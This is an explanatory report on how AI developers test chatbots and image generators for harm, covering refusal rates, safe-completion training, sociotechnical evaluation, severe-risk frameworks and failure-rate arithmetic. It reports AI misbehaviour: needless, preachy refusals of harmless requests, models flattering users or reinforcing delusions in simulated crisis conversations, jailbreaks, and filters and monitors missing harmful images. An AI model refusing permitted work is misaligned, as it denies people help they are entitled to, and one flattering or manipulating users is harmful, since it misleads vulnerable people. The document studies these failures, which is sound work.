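OpenAI's tests of that generator illustrate the trade-off. On requests from outside red teamers, the system with its filters alone produced forbidden output 4.5% of the time and refused permitted requests 5.9% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the first figure fell to 2.9% and the second rose to 14.4%. Red teamers tend to write borderline requests, so ordinary users would meet fewer wrongful refusals than this. Developers still need results like these before deciding whether another safeguard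 is worth adding.

### From refusals to safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model to either answer a request completely or not answer it at all. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI began training its models to give answers in between. It calls these safe completions, meaning the most helpful answers that stay within the safety policy.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, beginning with a question about the wiring and battery needed to set off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, answered in full when the question read like a technical exercise. It refused a slightly more suspicious wording that requested the same information. Its response depended on apparent intent, which a user can disguise. GPT-5 withheld the specifications even when the question sounded innocent, but suggested safety standards,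 manufacturers' data and licensed professionals.

Training has two stages. First, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail to a riskier one, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives when no part of the request is safe to fulfil. In the second stage, the model produces answers and receives a reward for each, which it learns to increase. One grader scores the answer's safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, on the same scale. The reward is

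*r* = *h* × *s*

A detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy gets zero reward however useful it is, because *s* is zero. A curt refusal is perfectly safe, but if its helpfulness is, for illustration, only 0.1, its reward is also 0.1. A refusal that offers good alternatives might get 0.6, so the reward encourages the model to say something useful even when it refuses.

The formula also has a weakness, because multiplying the two scores means that higher helpfulness can partly make up for lower safety. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety earns 0.63, slightly more than the perfectly safe refusal. A model could therefore learn to accept mild violations when they make an answer much more useful, even though OpenAI describes the aim as being helpful within strict safety limits.

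OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to depend on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but no usable instructions, and it should still decline if the user says they intend to hurt someone.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and sampled four answers per prompt from each model. One comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways, so GPT-5's results can't be attributed to better safety training alone. GPT-5's safety score was 9 percentage points higher on prompts that could be innocent or malicious, and 10 points higher on clearly malicious ones.

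In the controlled comparison, safe completions made the model safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on the rest, with a small decline, noted in a footnote, on malicious requests about wrongdoing. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but a flat refusal gets the lowest score by definition, so some of that gain was guaranteed.

The human ratings are better evidence. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote which answer or seeing OpenAI's policy.

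| | Trained to refuse | Trained on safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison: rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled comparison: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 against GPT-5 Thinking: rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 against GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The mistakes became milder too. In the controlled comparison, the share of answers that people rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

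The trials are good evidence that a developer can reduce refusals without making a chatbot more dangerous. They are weaker evidence about requests containing images, since Yuan and colleagues give no separate results for those. The method may also transfer poorly to image generators. A chatbot can leave the dangerous detail out of a written answer and keep the rest, but an image generator probably can't make a fake nude harmless without producing a different picture.

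Safe completions can also irritate users. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that users found the previous model too cautious or preachy. When someone asked for help calculating an arrow's flight in long-distance archery, GPT-5.2 Instant explained at length that it could not help hit a real target, then offered general physics, invented numbers or help with a story. Declining the risky part and proposing alternatives is much of what the training rewards, but this request carried hardly any risk. GPT-5.3 Instant instead asked about the bow and the distance.

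Researchers are still working on the balance. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals without changing the decision to refuse.

OpenAI says GPT-5.3 Instant significantly reduced needless refusals, but the announcement includes no figure. The model did worse than its predecessor on sexual content and self-harm, though its score on nonviolent wrongdoing rose from 83.2% to 92.1%. Without a measure of needless refusals, nobody outside the company can tell whether users gained enough to make up for the declines.

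## The view that testing outputs does not show harm in use

The case for release relies mostly on counts of what models produce, as do many complaints about needless refusals. Researchers who take a sociotechnical view, which treats a technology and its users as one system, think these counts leave out much of what determines whether anyone gets hurt. They think harm comes from the model, the person and the setting together, so testing the model alone can't show how much harm it will do.

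Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, drew on safety engineering to turn this view into a plan for testing. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to examine each part of a process separately, work out how it could fail, and add up the results. This works badly where people and software interact freely, because accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers intended.

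Weidinger and colleagues therefore want tests at three levels:

- Capability: what the system produces, and the quality of parts such as its training data and filters.
- Human interaction: what happens to people who use the system or see what it produces.
- Systemic impact: what the system does to society, the economy and the environment.

Testers can work on all three levels at once, and one exercise can cover two of them. Red teaming measures capability if the testers record what the model produced, and human interaction if they record how hard it was for a person to get the model to misbehave.

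### One photograph at three levels

Suppose a man photographs a mole on his back and asks a chatbot whether he should worry. The mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but the chatbot tells him it's harmless.

To test capability, a developer could collect photographs of moles with confirmed diagnoses and count how often the model labels a melanoma as harmless. The developer could also compare results for light and dark skin, or for sharp and blurred pictures. HealthBench, the test OpenAI uses for health advice, also tests capability, because it scores answers and doesn't follow patients.

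The second level concerns what the man does next. He may believe the chatbot or ask his sister, a nurse. To find out what people do, researchers would have to give the chatbot to some people and not to others, then record who sees a doctor.

A model that makes fewer mistakes in output tests can still cause more harm in use. In a hypothetical example, two models each assess the same 1,000 melanomas. Model A calls 20 of them harmless, and 80% of the people it reassures, or 16 people, do not see a doctor. Model B calls 40 harmless but always adds that a doctor should check, so only 25% of those people, or 10, do not see one.

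An interaction study can also show that a model reduces harm. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people would have ignored the mole without a chatbot, and nine in ten of those whom model A warns go to a doctor. With model A, 114 people stay at home instead of 300, even though the model makes mistakes.

The third level covers effects across a whole country. If a million people with harmless moles ask the chatbot and it wrongly alarms 5% of them, doctors get 50,000 needless appointments, and people with cancer may wait longer. A model that sent everyone to the doctor would never miss a melanoma and would do its users little harm, but it could overwhelm clinics. Weidinger and colleagues also point out that people may trust a system more when their friends and coworkers all use it. The share of people who believe a wrong answer could therefore rise after release.

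This objection matters more for some harms than for others. A fake nude of a real person is nearly a harm as soon as the generator shows it to the user, so the rate at which Images 2.5 produces forbidden pictures is fairly direct evidence. Bad medical advice harms someone only if they believe it and act on it. Emotional dependence is even less directly tied to any single answer, because it develops over weeks or months.

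### What the survey of 200 tests found

In their survey, Rauh and colleagues found that few tests went beyond the first level. They looked for English-language tests published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations for the names of harms and well-known models. They also read the models' system cards, followed citations, and asked other researchers to submit tests through a public form.

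Rauh and colleagues included a publication if it contained an evaluation and reported results for a generative model. The evaluation could be a set of prompts with a way of scoring the answers, or a method such as red teaming. They sorted the evaluations by method, level, medium and the six areas of their taxonomy. They recorded the medium of the evaluation separately from the media the model could handle, because people often test multimodal models with text alone.

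Rauh and colleagues found a modality gap, a risk gap and a context gap. Most tests covered only text, while four covered audio output and none covered video. They suggest that text models attracted more research because those models spread so fast. Models that produced convincing voices and music already existed, so the modality gap wasn't due to a lack of things to test. Because of this gap, nobody had a test for whether voice generators work worse in some dialects, a problem already well documented in speech recognition.

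The risk gap was widest for harms to human autonomy, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Even the 95 tests of representation and toxicity covered a narrow range. In 23% of them, researchers measured bias through links between binary gender and occupation, such as assuming that nurses are women. Six of these tests measured only those links, while the others included more groups or stereotypes. Several other discrimination tests covered only binary gender or skin colour, so they would miss prejudice about disability, age, religion or class.

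Most tests examined a model's output in isolation, which left a context gap. Tests of how people interact with a model, and of its effects on society, were rare, though they were more common for harms to autonomy and for socioeconomic harms. One likely reason is that outsiders can send prompts to a commercial model but usually can't inspect its training data or filters, let alone observe its users.

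A count like this is a rough guide because Rauh and colleagues did not check the quality of the tests. One good video test could be more useful than a dozen nearly identical gender tests. But where they found no test, developers had nothing ready-made to use.

All 16 of the researchers who made this criticism worked at Google DeepMind, which tests its own models mostly by their outputs. In the company's 2024 account of its methods, Weidinger and colleagues accept the main point, writing that tests centred on the model do not show whether a user who receives false information will be misled or will notice the mistake.

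### What has changed since 2023

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance more broadly and more rigorously.

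Dozens of tests were available by 2023, so a lack of them can't be the main reason that reporting on bias declined. Interviews suggest another explanation, which is that developers gave low priority to disclosures about social impact unless these helped people adopt the product or satisfied a legal requirement.

Reuel and colleagues left out tests of effects on people and society, so their count can't show whether the context gap has narrowed. They argue that these effects depend on how people use a model, and that its developer often doesn't know enough to assess them. This is a fair point about models that other companies build into their own products, but it is less convincing for ChatGPT, because OpenAI runs the app itself and more than a billion people use it each week.

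The modality gap has narrowed, at least at OpenAI. The company has published error rates for Sora 2's video filters and now tests its voice models on recordings of real conversations. It reports that, on the voice tests, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96 on self-harm, up from 0.89 for the older voice model, but 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88. These scores measure the model's replies, not how many people became dependent on it.

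### A grammar test that became a test of bias

A test is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. Rauh and colleagues give the example of Winogender and WinoBias, two sets of sentences from 2018. Researchers built them to test how well software identifies whom a pronoun refers to. One such sentence might be "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair." Software that associates mechanics with men may wrongly match "she" to the customer.

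That is a sensible test for software that interprets pronouns, but the same sentences then became a standard way for developers to measure social bias in large language models generally, which is a much broader problem. OpenAI drew on the idea when it examined its image generator DALL-E 2, and researchers who built new image tests also chose to test gender and occupation.

A model could score perfectly on such a test, pairing "she" with mechanics as readily as "he", and still describe every wheelchair user as helpless. The score would be accurate for what the test covers, but Rauh and colleagues warn that treating it as a measure of social bias in general can create a false sense of security.

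Developers reuse tests because it saves work, makes results easier to compare and helps them meet tight deadlines. Rauh and colleagues accept some reuse, but advise developers to find out what a test was for, compare that with the new purpose, and consider using the existing test as a starting point for a better one.

Converting one medium into another can also make a test less valid. Suppose a developer checks generated pictures for gender bias by having software caption them, then running a text test on the captions. If the software tends to call anyone on a motorcycle a man, the captions will show a different bias from the one in the pictures.

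Developers can correct some of these faults. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench because they have more chances to include something the graders reward. On the version for clinicians' work, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. The adjusted score is a better measure of the quality of the advice, but it still doesn't show what patients or doctors would do with it.

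### Why developers still rely on output tests

Output tests are fast, and developers can repeat them on every version of a model. OpenAI changed the everyday model in ChatGPT four times between March and August 2026. Researchers who followed a group of users for those six months would have started with one model and finished with another. According to Weidinger and colleagues, Google's largest early Gemini model needed so many evaluations that its teams used software to imitate human reviewers.

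Studies of people are also poor at finding rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a study needs about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. And it would be wrong to give suicidal people an untested chatbot to find out whether it harms them.

These are good reasons to keep output tests, but studies of people are still useful because what researchers learn about people may remain true when the model changes. If a trial showed that a plain warning gets most people to have a mole checked, the developer could use an output test to confirm that each new version gives the warning. The developer would need another trial only if a new version behaved in a way the first trial hadn't covered.

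Developers of a general-purpose model also don't know all the ways people will use it. Rauh and colleagues suggest that developers imagine particular uses, map the steps a user would take, and start with the riskiest. Some uses, such as checking a mole, are easy to foresee. But imagining uses can't replace studying real ones, and Rauh and colleagues also call for monitoring after release.

Some long-term effects can't be measured before release. This is part of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, but by then it is harder to change. Weidinger and colleagues accept that the direct effects on society may be unknown before release, and propose forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies as a first indication. On the sociotechnical view, developers don't have to prove before launch that a model will be good for society,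 since nobody could, but a score of 99% on an output test can't replace the missing evidence.

### Simulated users and mental-health tests

Developers can also reply that their tests now include much more of the conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* gave baseline results for sensitive conversations in October 2025, after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI said the changes led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards.

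By August 2026, OpenAI was testing models in long conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user responds to the model's last reply, so these tests can reveal a model that starts well but gradually gives in to the user. OpenAI judges every reply in these conversations, but only the final reply in its standard tests.

The result is the share of replies that follow OpenAI's policies, which can make a model sound safer than it is over a whole conversation. If 98% of replies are safe and failures are independent, about 18% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one unsafe reply. That share would be lower if failures cluster in a few conversations.

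Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a much larger test of this kind in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others and 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define 14 kinds of behaviour to look for. Half of these have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, so the results are more firmly connected to harm than if the behaviours had come from a company's own policy.

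The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. They almost never encouraged or assisted suicide. They did worse when a request looked like an ordinary task, and sometimes helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

Transluce also compared models in the companies' chatbot apps with the versions that programmers use. The apps showed banners pointing to sources of help but were otherwise not generally safer. For this harm, a test of the bare model may be a reasonable guide to the product, which supports the use of output tests.

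Simulation lets researchers test dangerous situations without putting anyone in crisis at risk, and repeat them with the same simulated users on every model. But the simulated users and the judges are also software. Rauh and colleagues warn that when related models evaluate one another, they can amplify shared blind spots. Transluce checked its simulated users and judges with human labelling and with anonymised data about real conversations from OpenAI and Anthropic.

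OpenAI has widened the range of its tests too. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test built with more than 80 licensed experts that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships, because most earlier tests had focused on emergencies. Two weeks later, OpenAI included the test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an update to those models. In August, OpenAI also began publishing separate tests for users under 18. It tested GPT-6 Astra with its protections for teenagers switched on. These tests take account of who the user is and which safeguards apply.

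### How far the newer tests reach

The table shows whom the model deals with in several kinds of test, and what the testers record.

| Test | Who uses the model | What the testers record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image tests | Nobody (fixed requests) | Whether each answer is safe |
| Simulated-user tests | Software playing a person | Whether the model's replies are safe or helpful |
| OpenAI's online experiments, August 2026 | Real users | Undesirable replies |
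| Be My AI trial, 2023 | Blind and low-vision people | Errors and complaints that users report |
| GPT-4o persuasion study, 2024 | More than 3,800 people | Changes in opinion, at once and a week later |

A simulated user can show how a model responds to a lonely person, but not how a lonely person responds to the model. It can't stop seeing friends or cancel an appointment with a therapist. Even when OpenAI tried GPT-5.6 Sol in online experiments, the result it published was about the model's replies. (The experiments did not show the decline on self-harm that its simulated users had found.)

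Only the persuasion study measured a change in people and checked whether it lasted. It shows that a developer can do this kind of research on an everyday harm. A developer could study emotional reliance in a similar way by asking volunteers to use a voice model for a month, then comparing their loneliness and time spent with friends to those of a group that didn't use it. A month is too short to reveal every effect, but the results would be more direct evidence of dependence than the fall in GPT-Live-1's score from 0.88 to 0.82.

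The newer tests hardly measure effects on society. Transluce has released data on how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which could help researchers judge how realistic a test is. The data would not show whether people who use a chatbot are less likely to see a therapist, or whether a country's suicide rate has changed. Researchers need health records and years of data to answer those questions.

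## The view that severe risks should decide a release

Developers would learn more about everyday harm from studies of real users, but these studies take time and staff. Some people who worry about AI catastrophes would rather devote both to severe risks. They argue that everyday harms are limited and that a developer can usually correct them after release, while a catastrophe could kill thousands of people before anyone can respond. They conclude that severe risks should get priority in testing and should decide whether a model is released.

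The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applied this view to a Google model in *The Gemini 1.5 Report* (2024). Google had reported a large drop in toxic answers. Mowshowitz was uncomfortable calling this "safety", a word he thinks people use for too many things, and he would have treated the improvement as a reason to loosen other restrictions. Google had also tested whether the model served some groups worse than others. Mowshowitz let readers decide how much such harms matter, but classed them as "fully mundane and reputational risk".

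Gemini 1.5 Pro was harder than earlier Google models to talk into forbidden answers, so by Google's measure it was among the company's safest. But Mowshowitz noted that a skilled attacker could still jailbreak it within an hour and would then control a more capable model than before, which made it the least safe yet in that attacker's hands. He wasn't alarmed, because he thought even a fully jailbroken model of that generation could do little damage. Still, the worst possible misuse had become slightly worse while refusal scores improved, and someone who read only about toxicity would miss this.

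In *Gemini 3* (2025), Mowshowitz called a later Google model relatively unsafe in practical use because it tended to invent things and flatter users. But he saw no severe-risk problem and did not think Google was wrong to release it. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026), he gave the next version's "mundane safety numbers" one sentence before turning to the severe-risk tests. Zach Stein-Perlman had similar priorities in his 2024 comments on OpenAI's GPT-4o card. He highlighted the severe-risk tests, including some that two outside organisations, METR and Apollo, had run after the model was in use.

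### Why severity might come first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. At that scale, even a small reduction in risk can be worth a lot. Suppose a month of extra testing lowers the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by one in 1,000, which saves ten lives on average. If it lowers the chance by only one in 100,000, the average is a tenth of a life, and a month spent improving how a chatbot answers suicidal people could easily do more good. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so the scale of a harm isn't enough to show that severe risks should decide a release.

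The argument also depends on what a developer can correct. If a chatbot gives bad advice about rashes, the developer can retrain it, but nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen once someone has used them. A commenter on *The Gemini Incident Continues*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, argued similarly that Gemini's inaccurate pictures of people were the kind of failure that does almost no real harm if Google quietly fixes it within a couple of weeks. That is more plausible for an inaccurate historical scene than for a fake nude that has already spread.

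Finally, a developer will not stop many launches, because each delay costs money and helps competitors. If staff ask for a delay whenever scores on gore tests fall, managers may take the next warning about biological weapons less seriously. The argument that everyday tests take up scarce testing time is weaker. Software runs most of those tests, while a thorough biology test may require experts and a laboratory, so dropping the everyday tests would free little expert or laboratory time.

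### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and it describes two levels of capability for each. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a novel pathogen.

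Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests. It chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached the High or Critical level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for more research. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions. If a model has reached High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development.

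Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's capability levels. If a model reaches one, Google must judge that its protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. In April, Google added a lower set of levels for risks that are significant but not severe.

When a model crosses a risk threshold, developers usually add safeguards rather than cancel the launch. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz called OpenAI's 2025 rules a large retreat from its earlier commitments, but added that little had changed in practice, since the old rules also let OpenAI use safeguards to reduce the risk. He also doubts that the safeguards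 will hold.

The highest threshold, Critical, has already led OpenAI to tighten its precautions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and has since released the model.

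These rules leave a lot to judgement. Neither company says in numbers what "sufficiently minimize" or "acceptable" means. Both sets of rules also allow comparisons with other developers' models. Google may count the added risk of a release as low if similar models with few protections are already available. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If it does, it must say so publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

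### Everyday harms have no published limit

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to publish a failure rate for everyday harms above which it would stop a release. The nearest equivalents are Google's launch thresholds for child safety, but in the Gemini 3 Flash model card Google reports that the model met them without disclosing what they are.

| | Severe risks | Everyday harms |
|---|---|---|
| What most tests ask | Whether the model is able to do something dangerous | How often the model or product does something forbidden |
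| How testers treat refusals | They use a version that hardly ever refuses | They usually count a refusal as a success |
| Limit set in advance | Written descriptions of capability, with warning scores for some tests | Child-safety thresholds at Google, without published figures |
| Published consequence of exceeding it | The developer must add safeguards or hold the model back | None |

Developers may set a limit without publishing the model's score. The card for OpenAI's Images 2.5 gives a limit for biology and cyberattacks but no scores, so readers can't tell how close the models came to it. For everyday harms, the card reports failure rates but sets no limit.

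OpenAI keeps making its everyday tests harder, so a model that fails on 1% of this year's prompts may be safer than one that failed on 1% of last year's. That is a good reason not to publish a single maximum failure rate. But developers could describe unacceptable everyday outcomes in words, as they do dangerous abilities, and those descriptions would stay the same when the tests change. A developer might promise, for example, not to release an image generator if testers with no special skill can regularly get it to make sexual pictures of a real person.

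### Severe-risk tests of models that see and draw

When OpenAI released GPT-4V in 2023, it largely carried over its severe-risk assessment of GPT-4, the model to which it had added vision. This was a weak inference, because GPT-4V could do nearly everything GPT-4 could and could also look at pictures. Someone growing a pathogen might show it a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what had gone wrong. GPT-4's result was therefore a minimum estimate of the danger. (The model's mistakes with scientific images were some reassurance.)

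Google also reused a result for Gemini 3 Flash, but it had a better reason. The more capable Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical levels in Google's tests, so Google concluded that Flash was unlikely to reach them either. Developers can now test what vision adds, as OpenAI does by including multimodal questions about virology experiments in its biology tests.

An image generator is harder to test because it answers in pictures. For Images 2.5, OpenAI took biology and cyber questions written for language models and prompted the image models to draw a picture showing their working and a final answer. It graded only the final answer. OpenAI did not run a similar test for AI self-improvement, on the grounds that an image model can't write and run code.

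This tests whether the model knows something dangerous and can write it legibly in an image, but not whether a drawing helps someone more than text would, as a clear diagram of laboratory equipment might. Because OpenAI graded only the final answer, a picture with useful steps but a wrong answer would count as a failure by the model and make it look safer.

OpenAI still protected the models as if they had reached the High level in biology. A monitor checks uploaded and generated pictures against a special biological policy, and other models and human reviewers look for users who repeatedly seek dangerous help. OpenAI says the monitor catches about the same share of dangerous material as its text equivalent, with a similar share of false alarms, but it doesn't publish either figure.

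### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Whether a harm counts as severe can determine whether anyone tests for it before release. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, included persuasion. A model would be rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three risk categories. Some of the model's texts swayed readers more than human-written texts did, but its texts were not more persuasive overall, according to a story from The Verge reposted in beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*. The overall rating was the highest of the four category ratings, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model, which OpenAI's rules allowed it to release.

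OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company's recent models had already reached medium, and it would no longer specifically evaluate models for persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the update as a whole as a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most".

OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping persuasion. It said that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content, and that persuasion did not fit the framework's new criteria. Those criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

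OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed. Mowshowitz thinks it must be the last one, which leaves out harms that people can deal with after they start. He sees some sense in leaving these out, but argues that persuasion may not stay reversible, because people convinced by an AI may not want to undo the effect. In his view, OpenAI was thinking only of persuasion that is "mundane and reversible". Mowshowitz is one of the clearest advocates of putting severe risks first, yet he objects to how OpenAI decided which risks are severe.

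Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among four areas of severe risk. To test for this, Google had 610 people either talk with a chatbot or read flashcards containing common arguments. In some of the conversations, Google told the chatbot to persuade people and gave it manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 3 Pro did not come near the level that would trigger an alert.

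Mowshowitz praised Google for running the test but criticised how it reported the results. Google gave odds ratios of 3.44 and 3.57, which compare the odds of an effect with the chatbot to the odds with the flashcards, but did not report how often the effects occurred with the flashcards. An odds ratio of 3.57 could mean that about 3.5% of chatbot users changed their minds compared with 1% of flashcard readers, or 78% compared with 50%.

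Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's rules in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It is the only one of the four for which OpenAI sets no capability levels, and the company calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence operations, which involve many accounts acting together, but it is less convincing for one-to-one persuasion, which Google measured before release and OpenAI itself had studied with GPT-4o.

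### The reply: everyday harms already have victims

People who give everyday harms more weight reply that these harms are happening now, while the catastrophes are mostly forecasts. Everyday harms also fall on people other than the users who accept some risk in return for a useful product. A woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her did not choose to use the image generator and gets nothing from it. The victims of an engineered pandemic wouldn't have chosen the risk either, so the lack of choice doesn't distinguish her from them.

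Everyday harms also add up. At an illustrative rate of one seriously harmful picture in a million, people would still make about 208,000 of them a year with OpenAI's tools. Definitions of severe risk can miss harms spread across many incidents. OpenAI's governance framework gives the example of a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Sixty deaths after 60 separate conversations with a chatbot would not meet that description because they would not result from a single incident.

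Calling a harm "correctable" can mean that the developer can fix the model or that the harm itself can be undone. If a model encourages someone to kill themselves and they do, the developer can fix the model but can't undo the death. This harm is more limited than a catastrophe because it doesn't affect thousands of people at once, but it is just as irreversible for the person who died and their family.

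Severe risks may still deserve to come first when a developer has to choose, but all of this weakens the case for stopping a launch only for severe risks. Publishing a limit on how easily people can make sexual pictures of a real person would take almost no resources away from biology tests.

### When severe risks depend on safeguards too

Testing for severe risks also has more in common with testing for everyday harms than it used to. Until 2025, OpenAI relied mainly on its models being too weak to cause severe harm, even if someone jailbroke them. Now that models have crossed the thresholds, the decision to release them depends on whether they refuse harmful requests, whether filters catch harmful outputs and whether monitoring finds misuse. Developers have been measuring these things for everyday harms for years, and have run into unrepresentative prompts, unreliable graders and filters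 that miss unfamiliar cases. Google already tests for child-safety harms, persuasion, cyberattacks and self-proliferation in one programme, according to its answers to a questionnaire published by the OECD.

Failures on everyday tests can be evidence about severe risks, particularly when the same safeguard covers both. In Images 2.5, the same monitor enforces the ordinary content rules and the biological policy. The filters missed an estimated 22% of cases in the wrongdoing category, possibly because harmful diagrams look ordinary, and a diagram of a laboratory procedure could get past them for the same reason. OpenAI wrote a separate biological policy and tested the monitor on it, so the monitor may perform much better there, but the 22% miss rate is a good reason to want the results of those tests.

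Success on tests for everyday harms is weak evidence that a model's safeguards will prevent severe ones. A filter that stops 99% of attempts to make a fake nude prevents most of the harm those attempts would cause, but the same success rate against attempts to get help with a pathogen may prevent far less, because a determined attacker will keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

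## Whether test results predict what happens after release

If filters let through 1% of attempts to get a forbidden picture, users might see a few hundred such pictures a week or a few hundred thousand. The number depends on how many people try, which OpenAI's system cards don't report. Estimating harm from a failure rate also requires knowing how persistent those people are and how much damage each failure does.

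### From a failure rate to a number of pictures

The number of unsafe pictures that adversarial requests produce in a week is roughly

*U* = *N* × *a* × *f*

where *N* is the number of requests, *a* is the share of them that are adversarial, and *f* is the share of adversarial requests that end with the user seeing an unsafe picture.

When OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. The release included two models, Sunburst for especially precise work and Flare, which OpenAI recommends to developers for most applications. In the company's adversarial test, *f*, the share of adversarial requests that led to the user seeing an unsafe image, was 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare. OpenAI has not published *a*, the share of all requests that are adversarial. If we assume, without evidence, that it is one in a thousand, people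 would make about 3 million adversarial requests a week. They would see about 33,000 unsafe images a week at Sunburst's rate and about 42,000 at Flare's.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumption. The last column uses the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reported in November and assumes that Images 2.6 fails as often as Sunburst did.

| Assumed share of adversarial requests | Unsafe pictures a week at 3 billion | Unsafe pictures a week at 4 billion |
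|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 327 | 436 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,270 | 4,360 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32,700 | 43,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 327,000 | 436,000 |

Using Sunburst's failure rate instead of that of Images 2.0 reduces these numbers by only a third, while varying *a* across its plausible range changes them a thousandfold. The most valuable missing number for predicting harm is therefore *a*. OpenAI is in a good position to estimate it because its monitor already checks every prompt and picture that goes into the image generator. A count of flagged requests would miss those the monitor doesn't recognise, but even a rough figure would rule out most of the values in the table.

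The value of *f* is also uncertain because it depends on the mix of requests in OpenAI's test. If everyone with bad intentions wanted sexual pictures, *f* would be 0.52% and the estimate would fall from 33,000 to about 16,000. If they all wanted help with wrongdoing, *f* would be 2.86% and the estimate would rise to about 86,000.

The formula also leaves out innocent requests that produce unsafe pictures by accident, and an adversarial test can't measure these. If one in 100,000 ordinary requests did this, it would add about 30,000 unsafe pictures a week, nearly as many as the deliberate attempts.

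### Persistence and severity

Someone who fails once can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% in ten attempts and just over 50% in 64. Real attempts aren't independent. Some prompts may never work however often they are repeated, and account bans stop some people, but people also learn from refusals and reword their requests.

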